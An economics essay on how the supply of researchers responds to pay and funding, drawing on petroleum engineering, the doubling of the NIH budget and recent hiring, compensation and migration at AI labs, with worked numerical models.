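American oil companies hired few petroleum engineers for decades. When demand jumped in the early 2000s, they raised starting pay. According to Freeman and Salzman's summary of a study by Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, the number of petroleum engineering graduates began to rise within two to three years. By 2012 it was five times as high as in 2005–06.

The first increase came sooner than a four-year degree would allow, presumably because students switched from other subjects. Even if starting pay had doubled, a fivefold rise in new graduates would mean a supply elasticity of about 2.3. The total number of petroleum engineers must have grown far more slowly, since most of them had graduated before the boom. Petroleum engineering is also a small speciality that can draw on the rest of engineering, but engineering as a whole could not grow fivefold that way.

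Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, which have two of the largest programmes, limited their growth because they feared the job market would collapse. This made little difference, because other universities took the students. The price of oil roughly halved in the second half of 2014, while students who had enrolled at the height of the boom were still studying.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

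The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of basic biomedical research. Between 1998 and 2003 its annual budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then stopped growing. Freeman and Van Reenen studied this episode as a warning to anyone planning a similar surge in funding for physics and engineering.

The budget rose by 76 per cent when adjusted for consumer prices and by 66 per cent when adjusted for the cost of biomedical research. Research costs therefore rose about 6 per cent more than consumer prices, which absorbed roughly a tenth of the real increase, measured in logarithms. That is a small price effect for such a large increase in spending, though the cost index covers much besides researchers' pay.

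The number of researchers grew much less than funding did. Over the doubling period, the number of postdocs (researchers with recent doctorates who work in someone else's lab) in the biological sciences rose by 18 per cent, and the number of senior life science faculty rose by 13 per cent. Many of the additional postdocs were foreign-born, and about half of the foreign-born postdocs had earned their doctorates outside the United States. Immigration could supply researchers within the five years, which American doctoral programmes could hardly do.

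Much of the money went into larger grants. The NIH's standard grant to an individual researcher is the R01, and these are the figures for new projects:

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average grant | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |

Between 1997 and 2003 the number of new grants rose by 30 per cent and their average size by 59 per cent. A larger grant can pay for technicians, students and equipment as well as higher salaries, so the increase in size does not measure the price effect.

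The extra research is hard to find in the publication record. The biophysicist Frederick Sachs noted that the number of biomedical papers from American labs grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of American scientific articles. Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one, and found that the grant increased output only slightly. Some unsuccessful applicants presumably found money elsewhere, which would shrink the difference. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that counting papers ignores their quality and that nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling.

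Young scientists ran into trouble when growth in the NIH budget slowed. The budget rose by 3 per cent in 2004, 2.2 per cent in 2005 and not at all in the next two years, so by 2007 inflation had cut its value to 6.6 per cent below the 2004 level. The researchers the boom had attracted were now applying for their own grants. By 2006, the NIH was making about as many new awards as in 1997, while applications had risen by half. The success rate for applicants who had never held a grant fell from 20.5 per cent in 2003 to 14.7 per cent in 2006. The rate for established researchers also fell, from 35.1 to 23.6 per cent, but many of them already had a lab and a permanent post.

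In the 1970s, about three quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected that no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger number of postdocs in the 2000s would do so. The doubling of the NIH budget was only part of the cause. The ratio of postdocs to tenured faculty had been rising since the 1980s, and the average age at which scientists got their first R01 grant rose from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005. But the NIH did not use the extra money to reverse either trend.

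Scientists responded to worse odds of funding by applying more often. Successful applicants for new projects submitted an average of 1.6 proposals per award in 1997 and 2.1 in 2007. Writing and reviewing these proposals took time away from research, so tighter funding reduced research by more than the budget figures alone suggest.

A field can produce a glut without shrinking. Suppose 5 per cent of researchers leave each year and the field grows by 15 per cent a year for five years, from 1,000 people to about 2,000. In the fifth year it has room for 350 newcomers, 262 for growth and 88 to replace those who leave. If growth then stops, it needs only 100 newcomers a year. Openings for beginners have fallen by about 70 per cent, although nobody has lost a job and the field is about twice its original size.

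Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend slower, steadier growth. They assume that disruption rises faster than the speed of expansion, so that setting up five labs at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people added in a year, adding 500 people in one year causes five times as much disruption in total as adding 100 a year for five years. But slower growth also delays the research, which matters if the work is urgent.

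### Subsidising demand or supply

Romer thought that American governments had subsidized the demand for scientists when they should have done more to increase the supply. Tax credits and research grants give firms money to hire scientists, but firms can hire more of them only if universities train more. In Romer's view, universities often fail to do so because a college with a fixed number of teachers in each department finds it hard to move posts from the humanities to science. When more students want to study science, raising the standard for passing science courses is easier than moving posts.

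Twenty-one per cent of white students entering American colleges planned to major in natural science or engineering, but only 13 per cent of white graduates had done so. In a sample of 21 selective universities, 54 per cent of students in the more demanding mathematics courses got an A or B, compared with 85 per cent in comparable English courses. These figures fit Romer's account, but students may also leave science because they dislike it or came badly prepared. Neither comparison shows that colleges became stricter when demand for scientists rose.

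Engineering degrees provide a better test. American universities awarded about as many bachelor's degrees in engineering in 1995 as in 1981, but 1.7 times as many master's degrees. Romer suggests that departments can often keep part of the fees from master's students but not from undergraduates, and so have a reason to expand only their master's courses. However, bachelor's degrees rose in the late 1980s before falling back. A cobweb cycle after the defence boom of the early 1980s would produce the same pattern, even if departments had no reason to favour master's courses.

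Research grants can also increase supply in the wrong place. A professor's grant pays for doctoral students, who do much of the lab work and are trained for academic jobs. Between the early 1980s and 1995, the number of scientists and engineers in American universities within three years of earning their doctorates rose from 17,000 to 23,000, but the number in faculty posts stayed at about 8,500. Universities therefore had a glut of young scientists while firms might still have been short of them.

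Romer proposed spending about as much on supply as on demand, which meant $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year. One proposal was to pay colleges about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering degree, or $1 billion a year for 100,000 more graduates. That would raise the share of 24-year-olds with such a degree from 5.4 to 8 per cent. Britain's share had risen from 2.9 per cent in 1975 to 8.5 per cent. Another proposal was a fellowship of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study, which students could take to any university, so universities would have to compete for them.

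Ryoo and Rosen disagree with this approach. If students already respond to career prospects in engineering, a government that trains more engineers ahead of demand has to predict the market better than those students do. Petroleum engineering is also evidence against Romer's view, since universities as a group expanded fast even though two of the leading departments held back. But it was a specialised degree with employers ready to hire its graduates, whereas Romer's complaint was mainly about liberal arts universities, where a science department has to compete for posts with every other subject.

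Akcigit, Pearce and Prato's *Tapping into Talent* (2020) includes both R&D subsidies and financial help for students in one model of economic growth, fitted to Danish data on individuals' abilities, education and careers. R&D subsidies achieve less in this model than in standard growth models, because talented people have to choose research and get the education for it. The subsidies work better alongside education policy that helps talented young people who cannot afford to study. This supports Romer's view that money for research needs a supply of researchers to go with it, but it gives no reason to drop R&D subsidies. Help for students also takes longer to work, because it cannot produce researchers until the students have graduated.

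### Which delays apply to AI

A doctorate takes around five years or more, so most of the people who will finish one in machine learning before 2030 have already started. Raising pay now can do little to change how many finish, but it can change how many of them go into AI research afterwards.

Many AI researchers and engineers moved into the field from software, physics or mathematics and learned the work in months. For them, the one-year column in the first table is a better guide than the five-year column, and even the one-year column is cautious because it only doubles a small yearly intake. A lab can recruit from several large occupations at once, without waiting for a university to open a course. The National Academies report describes a similar move in the opposite direction, when physicists who could not find suitable jobs in physics went into finance.

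Immigration can change the supply of workers nearly as quickly. According to the National Academies' *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018), temporary visas let the number of engineers in the United States adjust with a lag of at most a year, which makes cycles faster and swings in pay smaller. Immigration increases the supply in the receiving country more than it increases the supply worldwide.

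When AI labs recruit from neighbouring occupations such as programming and physics, the employers who lose staff raise pay to keep the rest, so the next recruits cost more. Arrow described this spread of pay rises across linked markets.

Fast entry also fills some jobs much better than others. A good programmer can learn to run experiments in a few months, but not to lead a large training run. The doubling of the NIH budget produced a similar imbalance, with plenty of postdocs and far fewer positions running a lab. A surge of money for AI research may bring in many beginners while the number of people able to direct them grows slowly.

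The risk of a glut is larger in AI because growth has been so fast. If a field doubles in a year from 1,000 people and 5 per cent of them leave, it takes on 1,050 newcomers. If it then stops growing, it needs only 100 the next year to replace those who leave, about 90 per cent fewer. People who came from software can go back to it, but a doctoral student who chose a narrow speciality in 2026 because of that year's salaries will enter the market in 2031 or later and find it much harder to switch.

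## Supply to one employer, one country and the whole field

A lab can double its research staff within a year, even though a doctorate takes five years, because it can hire people who are already trained. The supply elasticity therefore depends on who is expanding and how much time they have. A single lab recruits mostly from other employers in the field, and a country can also recruit from abroad. The whole field grows only when people leave other work for AI research or finish training for it.

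### Two labs that swap staff

Suppose two labs each employ 500 researchers at $1 million a year. Each lab offers $2 million to 100 of the other's researchers, and all 200 accept. Each lab can announce 100 experienced recruits but still has 500 researchers, and their combined payroll has risen from $1 billion to $1.2 billion. If the 800 who stayed then negotiate the same pay, the payroll reaches $2 billion.

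Labs do get something for their money when they hire researchers from each other. Some people will suit their new employer better, and they bring knowledge of what the old one tried, though they spend weeks learning unfamiliar code. But this hiring doesn't add researchers to the field.

If only one lab had made offers, it would now have 600 researchers and its rival 400. Its managers would conclude, correctly for their own lab, that higher pay attracts researchers.

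A simple model of how researchers choose between labs shows how far the two views can differ. Let s be one lab's share of the field's researchers and η the supply elasticity of the whole field. Let ε measure how readily researchers move to a lab that pays more than the others. Then:

elasticity facing one lab = (1 − s)ε + sη

If ε is 4 and η is 0.5, a lab with a tenth of the field's researchers faces an elasticity of 3.65. A 1 per cent pay rise therefore brings it 3.65 per cent more researchers, provided its rivals leave pay unchanged. Only about one in seven of these recruits is new to the field. If every lab raises pay by 1 per cent, researchers have no reason to switch, and each lab's research staff grows by 0.5 per cent. Higher pay accounts for about a fifth of payroll growth (in logarithms) when the lab acts alone, and two thirds when all labs act together.

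The same formula works for a country, with s as its share of the world's researchers and ε as their readiness to move abroad. Researchers are less ready to move abroad than across town, and visa rules can reduce ε further.

### How much of the labs' growth is new supply

Epoch AI estimates that staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, which seems hard to reconcile with a shortage of researchers. Anthropic has kept up that pace since. Its headcount figures for 2023 come from The Information, and the later ones come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's registration filing.

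| Period | Staff at start | Staff at end | Growth per year | People added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 85 | 300 | 3.5 times | 215 |
| 2024 | 300 | 940 | 3.1 times | 640 |
| January 2025 to September 2026 | 940 | 5,300 | 2.7 times | 2,500 |

Anthropic's growth rate has slipped a little, but the company now adds more than ten times as many people a year as it did in 2023. OpenAI grew from 375 people in February 2023 to 770 later that year. More recently its staff has grown about 1.7-fold a year, according to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum post based on Epoch AI's data. Its author expects shortages of particular skills but no hard limit on finding staff before 2033. Such growth has to slow eventually, since the trend would give OpenAI 32 billion employees by July 2047, according to the same post.

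Most of these people are not researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open roles in March 2026. Research made up 12 per cent of them at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI, while sales and related jobs made up 31 and 28 per cent. If 12 per cent of the 4,360 people Anthropic added after 2024 were researchers, that would be about 520, or 2 per cent of the number of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. This estimate is rough, because a posting can lead to ten hires or none, but it shows that a lab can grow quickly while hiring a small share of the world's researchers.

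Staff counts also vary by source. Epoch AI relies on company statements and press reports, and warns that its figure for Google DeepMind may leave out support staff of the kind it would count at OpenAI. Market research firms often give higher numbers.

These are all net figures. A lab that grew by 1,000 may have hired 1,100 people and lost 100, or hired 2,000 and lost 1,000, and only the second lab would much resemble the two that swapped staff. The investor Paul Kedrosky has estimated that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Growth alone would produce a median about that short, even if nobody left. A company that grows 2.7-fold a year and loses no one doubles in eight and a half months, so half its staff have been there for less time than that. Epoch AI's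 *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows what the labs are looking for but not whom they hire or who leaves.

If every leading lab doubles its staff in a year, we can tell even without data on departures that the extra people came from outside those labs. They may have come from universities, start-ups, other technology companies or abroad. They are new supply to the labs, but they are new supply to AI research only if they were not already working in it.

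People hired straight out of education are the clearest addition to the supply of researchers, and Anthropic has been hiring relatively fewer of them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the share of junior positions in the company's technical hiring has fallen. It fell from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese account of their report. Teams found that Claude could do much of the routine coding that juniors used to do. A lab that hires mainly senior people depends on other employers to give beginners their first years of experience, and if every lab did the same, the supply of senior people would eventually shrink.

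Anthropic's accounts show that its personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier. If staff grew 2.7-fold, the cost per person slightly more than doubled, which would imply a supply elasticity of about 1.3. But most of the increase in personnel expenses was in share awards, whose cost can rise with the company's value, and the staff became more senior on average. Both make supply look less elastic than it was. The prospect of a rising share price may also have attracted people who would not have joined another employer for the same pay, which would make supply look more elastic.

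### From universities to large firms

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. They matched published researchers to the Census Bureau's quarterly records of jobs and earnings, and counted people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI and adjacent fields than in any other. This leaves out engineers who have never published, but it keeps track of people who stop publishing after they leave a university, whom a study based on papers alone would lose.

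The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. The proportion of academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent during the 2010s and early 2020s. The share of academics under 40 who moved each year to firms with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years of history rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The share moving to smaller or newer firms stayed at 2.6 per cent.

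The data also allow a rough estimate of the elasticity of the supply of researchers to American industry. Between 2001–2010 and 2011–2021, the number of AI researchers there rose from about 7,500 to 18,000, and their average earnings after inflation rose by about 30 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures imply an elasticity of a little over 3 across roughly a decade, which is close to the long-run estimates for research workers in general. But some of those people came from universities, so the elasticity for the whole field would be lower. Students may also have chosen AI because it had become exciting, in which case even the industry figure overstates the response to pay.

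Akcigit and colleagues studied how moving to industry affects a researcher's pay and output by comparing people who left universities for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. This is a better comparison than one with people who stayed put, because both groups were willing to change jobs. Going into industry raised earnings by 63 per cent relative to moving within academia, compared with 23 per cent for scientists in general.

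Three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers and obtaining 530 per cent more patents than the comparison suggests they would have otherwise. The percentage increase in patents is so large because academics obtain few of them. The chance of publishing anything in a given year fell by 30 percentage points, while the chance of obtaining a patent rose by only 6 points, so patents did not replace papers for most of those who stopped publishing.

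An academic who publishes fewer papers after joining a company is not necessarily doing less research. The company may keep its best training methods secret, so they appear in neither papers nor patents, and a researcher with much more compute may well discover more than before. But people outside the company can't learn from work it doesn't publish. A lab that hires an academic can therefore increase its own research while slowing research elsewhere, and a government that cares about the whole field should subtract that slowdown from the lab's gain.

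### When the teachers leave

A professor does research and trains future researchers. If a lab hires the professor, it gains a researcher now, but the field may have fewer researchers in five or ten years.

Suppose labs hire 100 professors, each of whom would have taken on one doctoral student a year. Other professors take half of those students, and the rest choose different careers. Current students still finish, so the number of new researchers stays the same for the first five years. After that, the field gains 50 fewer researchers a year. Ten years after the professors left, it is 250 researchers short, two and a half times the number of people the labs hired. If other professors had taken nine in ten of the students, the shortfall would be 50.

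The example depends on how easily a student can find another supervisor. Romer's complaint that universities are slow to move posts into science suggests that finding one can be hard. But professors who leave for high salaries also show students how well the field pays, and some of them later train junior colleagues in industry.

Akcigit and colleagues did not estimate the loss of teaching, and their exit rate probably exaggerates it. They count people as researchers from their first paper, so a doctoral student who publishes and then joins Google counts as leaving academia, even though universities exist partly to train such graduates. The researchers who leave are disproportionately young. About 70 per cent of those who went into industry stayed there over the next five years, and some of the rest came back.

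*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) provides more direct evidence by studying the departures of AI professors from North American universities. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. That is a real harm from losing teachers, but founding a company is a different outcome from becoming a researcher.

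Academics can also do research for industry without resigning. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021. These figures come from payroll records, which do not cover most consulting. A professor who spends one day a week at a company keeps the university post but may have less time for students.

### Researchers who move between countries

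The United States gets most of its elite AI researchers from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment classified NeurIPS authors by where they took their first degree and where they worked in 2025. Only 13 per cent had a first degree from the United States, but 34 per cent worked there. Although 89 per cent of the American graduates had stayed, they made up about a third of the elite researchers in the country.

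This supply has become less dependable. In 2022, 46 per cent of the researchers worked in the United States and 27 per cent in China. By 2025 China had overtaken the United States, with 41 per cent. The share of researchers with Chinese first degrees who were working in China rose from 57 to 69 per cent in three years. The Carnegie Endowment says the likely reasons are the growth of China's own AI industry and tighter American visa restrictions on Chinese graduate students. Competition from China's industry raises the pay an American employer has to offer, while visa restrictions can prevent a move at any salary.

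Akcigit and colleagues found that American companies rely similarly on foreign-born researchers, though they classified people by birthplace. Of the roughly 10,500 researchers that industry added between 2001–2010 and 2011–2021, about 4,300 were born in the United States, 2,300 in China and 1,200 in India.

Immigration enlarges a country's workforce in a field by less than the number of arrivals if the newcomers discourage local people from entering it. *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists in the United States* (2015), by Bound, Braga and colleagues, modelled firms that could hire new graduates, Americans from related occupations or foreigners, and estimated what would have happened by 2004 if firms had been unable to employ more foreigners than in 1994. Computer scientists would have earned 2.8 to 3.8 per cent more, and 7 to 13.6 per cent more Americans would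 have worked as computer scientists, but total employment in the occupation would have been 3.8 to 9 per cent lower. Foreign recruitment therefore enlarged the workforce and held down pay, but some of the arrivals took the place of Americans who would otherwise have joined.

Visa costs burden some employers much more than others. A White House proclamation of September 2025 imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers, for workers outside the country. It was to last twelve months unless extended. A lab that pays a researcher $1 million a year can treat the charge as a minor hiring cost, but for a university it exceeds the $87,000 that the average academic AI researcher earned in 2021. The immigration service later said that the payment did not apply to people already in the United States who changed to an H-1B from another status,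 such as a student visa. This protected the usual route from an American doctorate to an American job, but the charge still applied to recruits hired directly from abroad.

Although migration only moves researchers between countries, it can still increase research if the new employer gives them more compute or better colleagues. The prospect of emigrating may also persuade more students in China and India to study AI, including many who never leave.

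### Moving researchers between topics

A funder of one topic, such as AI safety, can attract researchers who already work on other topics. If they are willing to switch, supply to the topic should be more elastic than supply to the whole field.

Kyle Myers, in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), studied how medical scientists responded when the NIH offered grants for specific subjects. He found that even a small change in a scientist's direction required a large amount of expected funding. But the scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost of getting them to switch.

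Changing subject is probably easier in AI than in biology. A biologist who does so may need new equipment, new samples and years of reading, while an engineer who moves from making language models more capable to testing them for dangerous behaviour keeps most of the same tools. In both fields, reputation and unfinished projects still discourage people from moving. Such a move also leaves the total number of AI researchers unchanged, so it may fully satisfy a foundation that wants more safety testing but not help a government that wants more AI research overall.

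### Universities, public institutes and safety groups

When labs bid up pay, employers with no share in the labs' profits have to hire in the same market. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff that year and staff costs of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each. Much of that was share awards, so a rival would not have to offer as much in salary. Even so, a public institute with £10 million for pay could employ four people at that cost, or 100 at £100,000 each.

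Universities have mostly not tried to match the labs' pay, and have lost researchers instead. The best-paid 1 per cent of AI researchers in American industry earned at least $1.9 million in 2021, more than three times the 2001 figure after inflation. The equivalent figure for academics rose by 30 per cent, to $392,000. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22 per cent in real terms over the same period, though Akcigit and colleagues attribute the fall largely to more doctoral students and part-time teachers in the data. A study of university salaries alone would therefore show hardly any effect of the labs' spending.

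An employer that matches market pay on a fixed budget has to employ fewer researchers. If pay rises by 60 per cent and the budget stays at $50 million, an institute that had 100 researchers can afford 62. The labs' extra spending then reduces public-interest research, even if total research increases. Akcigit and colleagues consider universities well placed to do long-term safety work and to check companies' claims independently, both of which commercial employers have less reason to fund.

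There is good evidence that many people accept less money to work on something they believe in. Only 3.4 per cent of academic AI researchers left for industry each year even when the rewards for moving were large, though some of those who stayed may not have had a well-paid offer from industry. Staff at safety groups often have the skills to work at an AI lab and choose not to.

Whether this protects a safety group from rising pay depends on how researchers think about the pay they give up. Some want enough to live comfortably and do not care what the labs offer beyond that. A group that employs them at $300,000 can keep doing so when lab pay rises from $500,000 to $800,000. Others will accept a fixed percentage discount of, say, 40 per cent. They also cost $300,000 at first, but they want $480,000 when lab pay reaches $800,000. The group still pays them far less than the labs would, but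 their cost has risen by 60 per cent, as lab pay has. If a safety group employs both kinds, its costs will rise more slowly than the labs', and it will probably lose some of the researchers who expect a fixed discount.

Commitment to the mission also helps safety groups keep staff more than it helps them recruit, because the most committed people are the most likely to be working on safety already. METR, which had access to funding but too few people to hire, may be an example. The headline of the Chinese report on METR's difficulties was that even $500,000 a year could not fill the posts. More money for safety groups may therefore do little in the first year except move people between groups, unless it also reaches researchers at the labs who are willing to change topic.

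## What the pay of AI researchers does and does not show

High pay for AI researchers can have several causes, and what extra money would buy depends on the cause. When $500,000 a year will not fill a post, a shortage of researchers is the obvious explanation, but not the only possible one. Many published pay figures also include people who do no research, or count shares that have risen in value since the employer awarded them.

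### What the published figures include

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts this at $106,920 per employee per month, or almost $1.3 million a year. That figure matches the total divided among the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September. Anthropic had fewer employees in July. If its staff kept growing 2.7-fold a year, it had about 4,700 employees on average over the quarter, and the monthly cost was about $120,000 each.

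Average pay across a company is a poor guide to what its researchers earn. Research made up only 12 per cent of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026. If researchers are also 12 per cent of its staff, average pay of $1.3 million could mean $1.9 million for researchers and $1.2 million for everyone else, or $4.8 million and $800,000.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports a $2.0 billion charge for Anthropic's donation-matching programme in the same quarter. The $1.7 billion cannot include this charge, which is larger. If the company matches its employees' gifts, those who plan to give money away may regard the programme as part of their pay.

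Share awards are harder to interpret. American accounting rules generally value an award on the day the company grants it and spread the cost over the years the employee has to stay. If the shares later rise tenfold, the employee is much richer but the recorded cost does not change. When Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, its outstanding employee options and stock units covered shares worth $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The options let their holders buy shares for $2.91 on average. Most of their value therefore comes from Anthropic's growth, and the company did not have to offer anywhere near $44 million to hire the typical employee.

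Individual amounts also differ widely from the average. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. The average also changes with the share price. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78. At the middle of that range, 100,000 shares were worth $7.4 million. When the price reached $115.10 on the first day of trading, the same shares were worth $11.5 million, without any negotiated raise.

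OpenAI's share awards cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, more than Anthropic's entire pay bill, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI excludes this cost from the adjusted operating loss it reports to investors. Its British arm paid an average of £2.3 million per employee in 2025, mostly in salary (about £794,000) and share awards (£1.5 million), according to Ingham's figures. Pay per head there more than doubled in a year, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026). The British arm does commercial work as well as research.

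The best-known offers to individuals came from Meta in 2025, when it was assembling a new AI research group. That June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Kabir notes that one recruit, whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left in September 2026 after a year. Such packages usually pay out over several years, and people who leave early give up the rest. If this one paid out evenly over five years, Meta would have paid about a fifth of the reported total.

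In China, specialists with three to five years' experience at ByteDance, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, routinely get 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) a year in cash and shares. Senior DeepSeek researchers expect at least 20 million yuan from another employer. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) attributes both figures to recruiters, who see the people considering a move and may benefit from making pay sound high. Still, unlike the company averages, these figures describe core technical staff.

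### Rising demand

Pay may have risen simply because labs want more researchers than before. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, twelve times what it was a year earlier, and its pay bill was only a tenth of that revenue. A company growing at that rate would push up pay in almost any specialised labour market.

The size of a pay rise is not enough to determine the supply elasticity. Suppose pay in a field has gone up by 59 per cent. If employers doubled their payroll, the number of researchers grew by 26 per cent and the elasticity is 0.5. If they quadrupled it, the number grew by 152 per cent and the elasticity is 2. Newspaper reports about salaries would look the same in both cases.

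High pay also may not be needed to keep people in research. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. For someone who would happily stay in that case, the whole value of the shares is rent, meaning pay beyond what is needed to keep them. One candidate admitted the thought made them unhappy, but others have a reason to give the answer the company wants. If many employees really would stay, their pay is high because other labs also want them.

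Such large sums may later reduce the supply of researchers. Fore reports that Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company's 2026 results. Somebody with $40 million can afford to retire, or to work for a university or a safety group for much less pay.

### Star pay

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains how small differences in ability can lead to enormous differences in pay under two conditions. The first is that several weaker performers cannot replace a better one. For example, most patients would pay far more than 10 per cent extra for a surgeon who saves 10 per cent more lives. The second is that one person's work can serve a huge market at little extra cost, as a singer's recordings do.

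Both conditions plausibly hold for the people who lead training runs. Suppose a lab plans to spend $1 billion on a run, and the best candidate to lead it would get 3 per cent more out of the money than the next best. The lab should be willing to pay that person $30 million more. If a second lab has the same plans, bidding may raise the offer by most of that amount. For a lab with a $10 million run, the same advantage is worth $300,000. The pay of the best people can therefore rise a hundredfold with compute budgets even if no one's ability changes.

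This kind of pay does not indicate a shortage of competent researchers. Only one person can be the best, however many good ones there are, so the best candidate might still be worth $30 million more than the runner-up even if a thousand competent newcomers joined the field.

Pay has become more unequal in the way Rosen's argument would predict. In the American data that Akcigit and colleagues studied, the pay of industry's best-paid AI researchers grew much faster than the average after 2001. ChinaTechNews reports that companies in China that used to make offers to mid-tier candidates now want almost only people from top universities who have already delivered whole projects at leading labs. But the 10-million-yuan specialists have only three to five years' experience. Today's beginners could catch up by about 2030 if experience sets these specialists apart, but more training will help much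 less if the difference is talent.

### Paying for know-how and buying teams

A lab may also pay for what a recruit learned at a rival. Suppose the rival spent $50 million on experiments to find which of several training methods works best. A recruit who knows the answer could save the lab most of that money, so it would be worth paying them several million dollars on top of normal pay. A second recruit from the same team would be worth much less, since the lab would already have the answer. Trade secret law forbids some of this sharing, but it is hard to stop people from avoiding ideas they have seen fail.

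Such payments benefit the whole field by reducing the repetition of old experiments, but they don't produce new discoveries or researchers. The premium for senior DeepSeek researchers may partly be a payment of this kind, but it may equally reflect their seniority or ability.

Large companies sometimes hire a whole team, either by buying its company or by licensing its technology and hiring the staff. In 2024 Microsoft reportedly paid the start-up Inflection about $650 million and hired most of its 70 or so employees. That is more than $9 million per person, though the money also paid for a licence and went largely to Inflection's investors. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI, whose co-founder Noam Shazeer had helped invent the transformer at Google.

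Some companies hire a team of researchers by buying their employer or licensing its technology. Salary statistics miss most of this spending, because the accounts record it as an acquisition or a licence. The buyer gets people who already work well together and who may be worth more as a team than separately. The deal also weakens or removes a competitor.

### Hiring researchers to keep rivals out

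An established company might raise researchers' pay to make research too expensive for start-ups. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) models this strategy.

1. An established company earns a yearly profit π, which it loses if a newcomer invents a better product.
2. Each potential newcomer needs one researcher, who costs w. It has a probability k of success, and success is worth V after the costs of entering the market. It therefore starts only if kV is greater than w.
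3. The established company sets the level of pay first, and hires every researcher that the newcomers do not.
4. When it raises pay, newcomers need a better chance of success, at least w/V, to break even. The least promising ones give up, and the company is less likely to lose its profit.

Raising pay is expensive because the company's existing researchers get the raise too. Suppose the company earns $10 billion a year and employs 500 researchers, and any extra recruits are worth exactly what they cost. Raising everyone's pay by $100,000 costs $50 million. If this lowers the chance of losing the market by one percentage point, it saves $100 million on average, so the raise is worthwhile. With 2,000 researchers, the same raise would cost $200 million and would not be worthwhile. In general, let f(w) be the probability that a newcomer takes over when pay is w, and let π be the company's annual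 earnings. The company pays more than a researcher is worth to its own work when −f′(w)π is greater than the number of researchers it employs.

The strategy of raising researchers' pay to deter new competitors is most effective when the supply of researchers is inelastic, because the company then needs to hire fewer people to raise pay. It slows progress only if those competitors would have made better use of researchers than the company does. In a fuller version of the model, fitted to American data, higher pay also draws people into research, but the harm from losing competitors outweighs the benefit of the extra researchers.

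Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use American data to motivate the model. Research spending rose as a share of GDP for most of the period from 1929 to 2020, while productivity growth and the rate at which new firms appeared declined. But the productivity figures begin only in 1948 and those on new firms in 1978, and much else about the economy changed over these decades.

The paper compares industries using data from 1970 to 2019. When established firms double their R&D, the share of firms that are new is about half a percentage point lower over the next five years. For comparison, roughly one firm in ten is new each year. The paper describes the effect as 0.76 points for each 1 per cent of extra R&D, but the regression uses the logarithm of R&D, so the effect of a 1 per cent increase is a hundred times smaller. Productivity growth is also lower when R&D doubles, but by a negligible amount,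 less than 0.01 percentage points a year.

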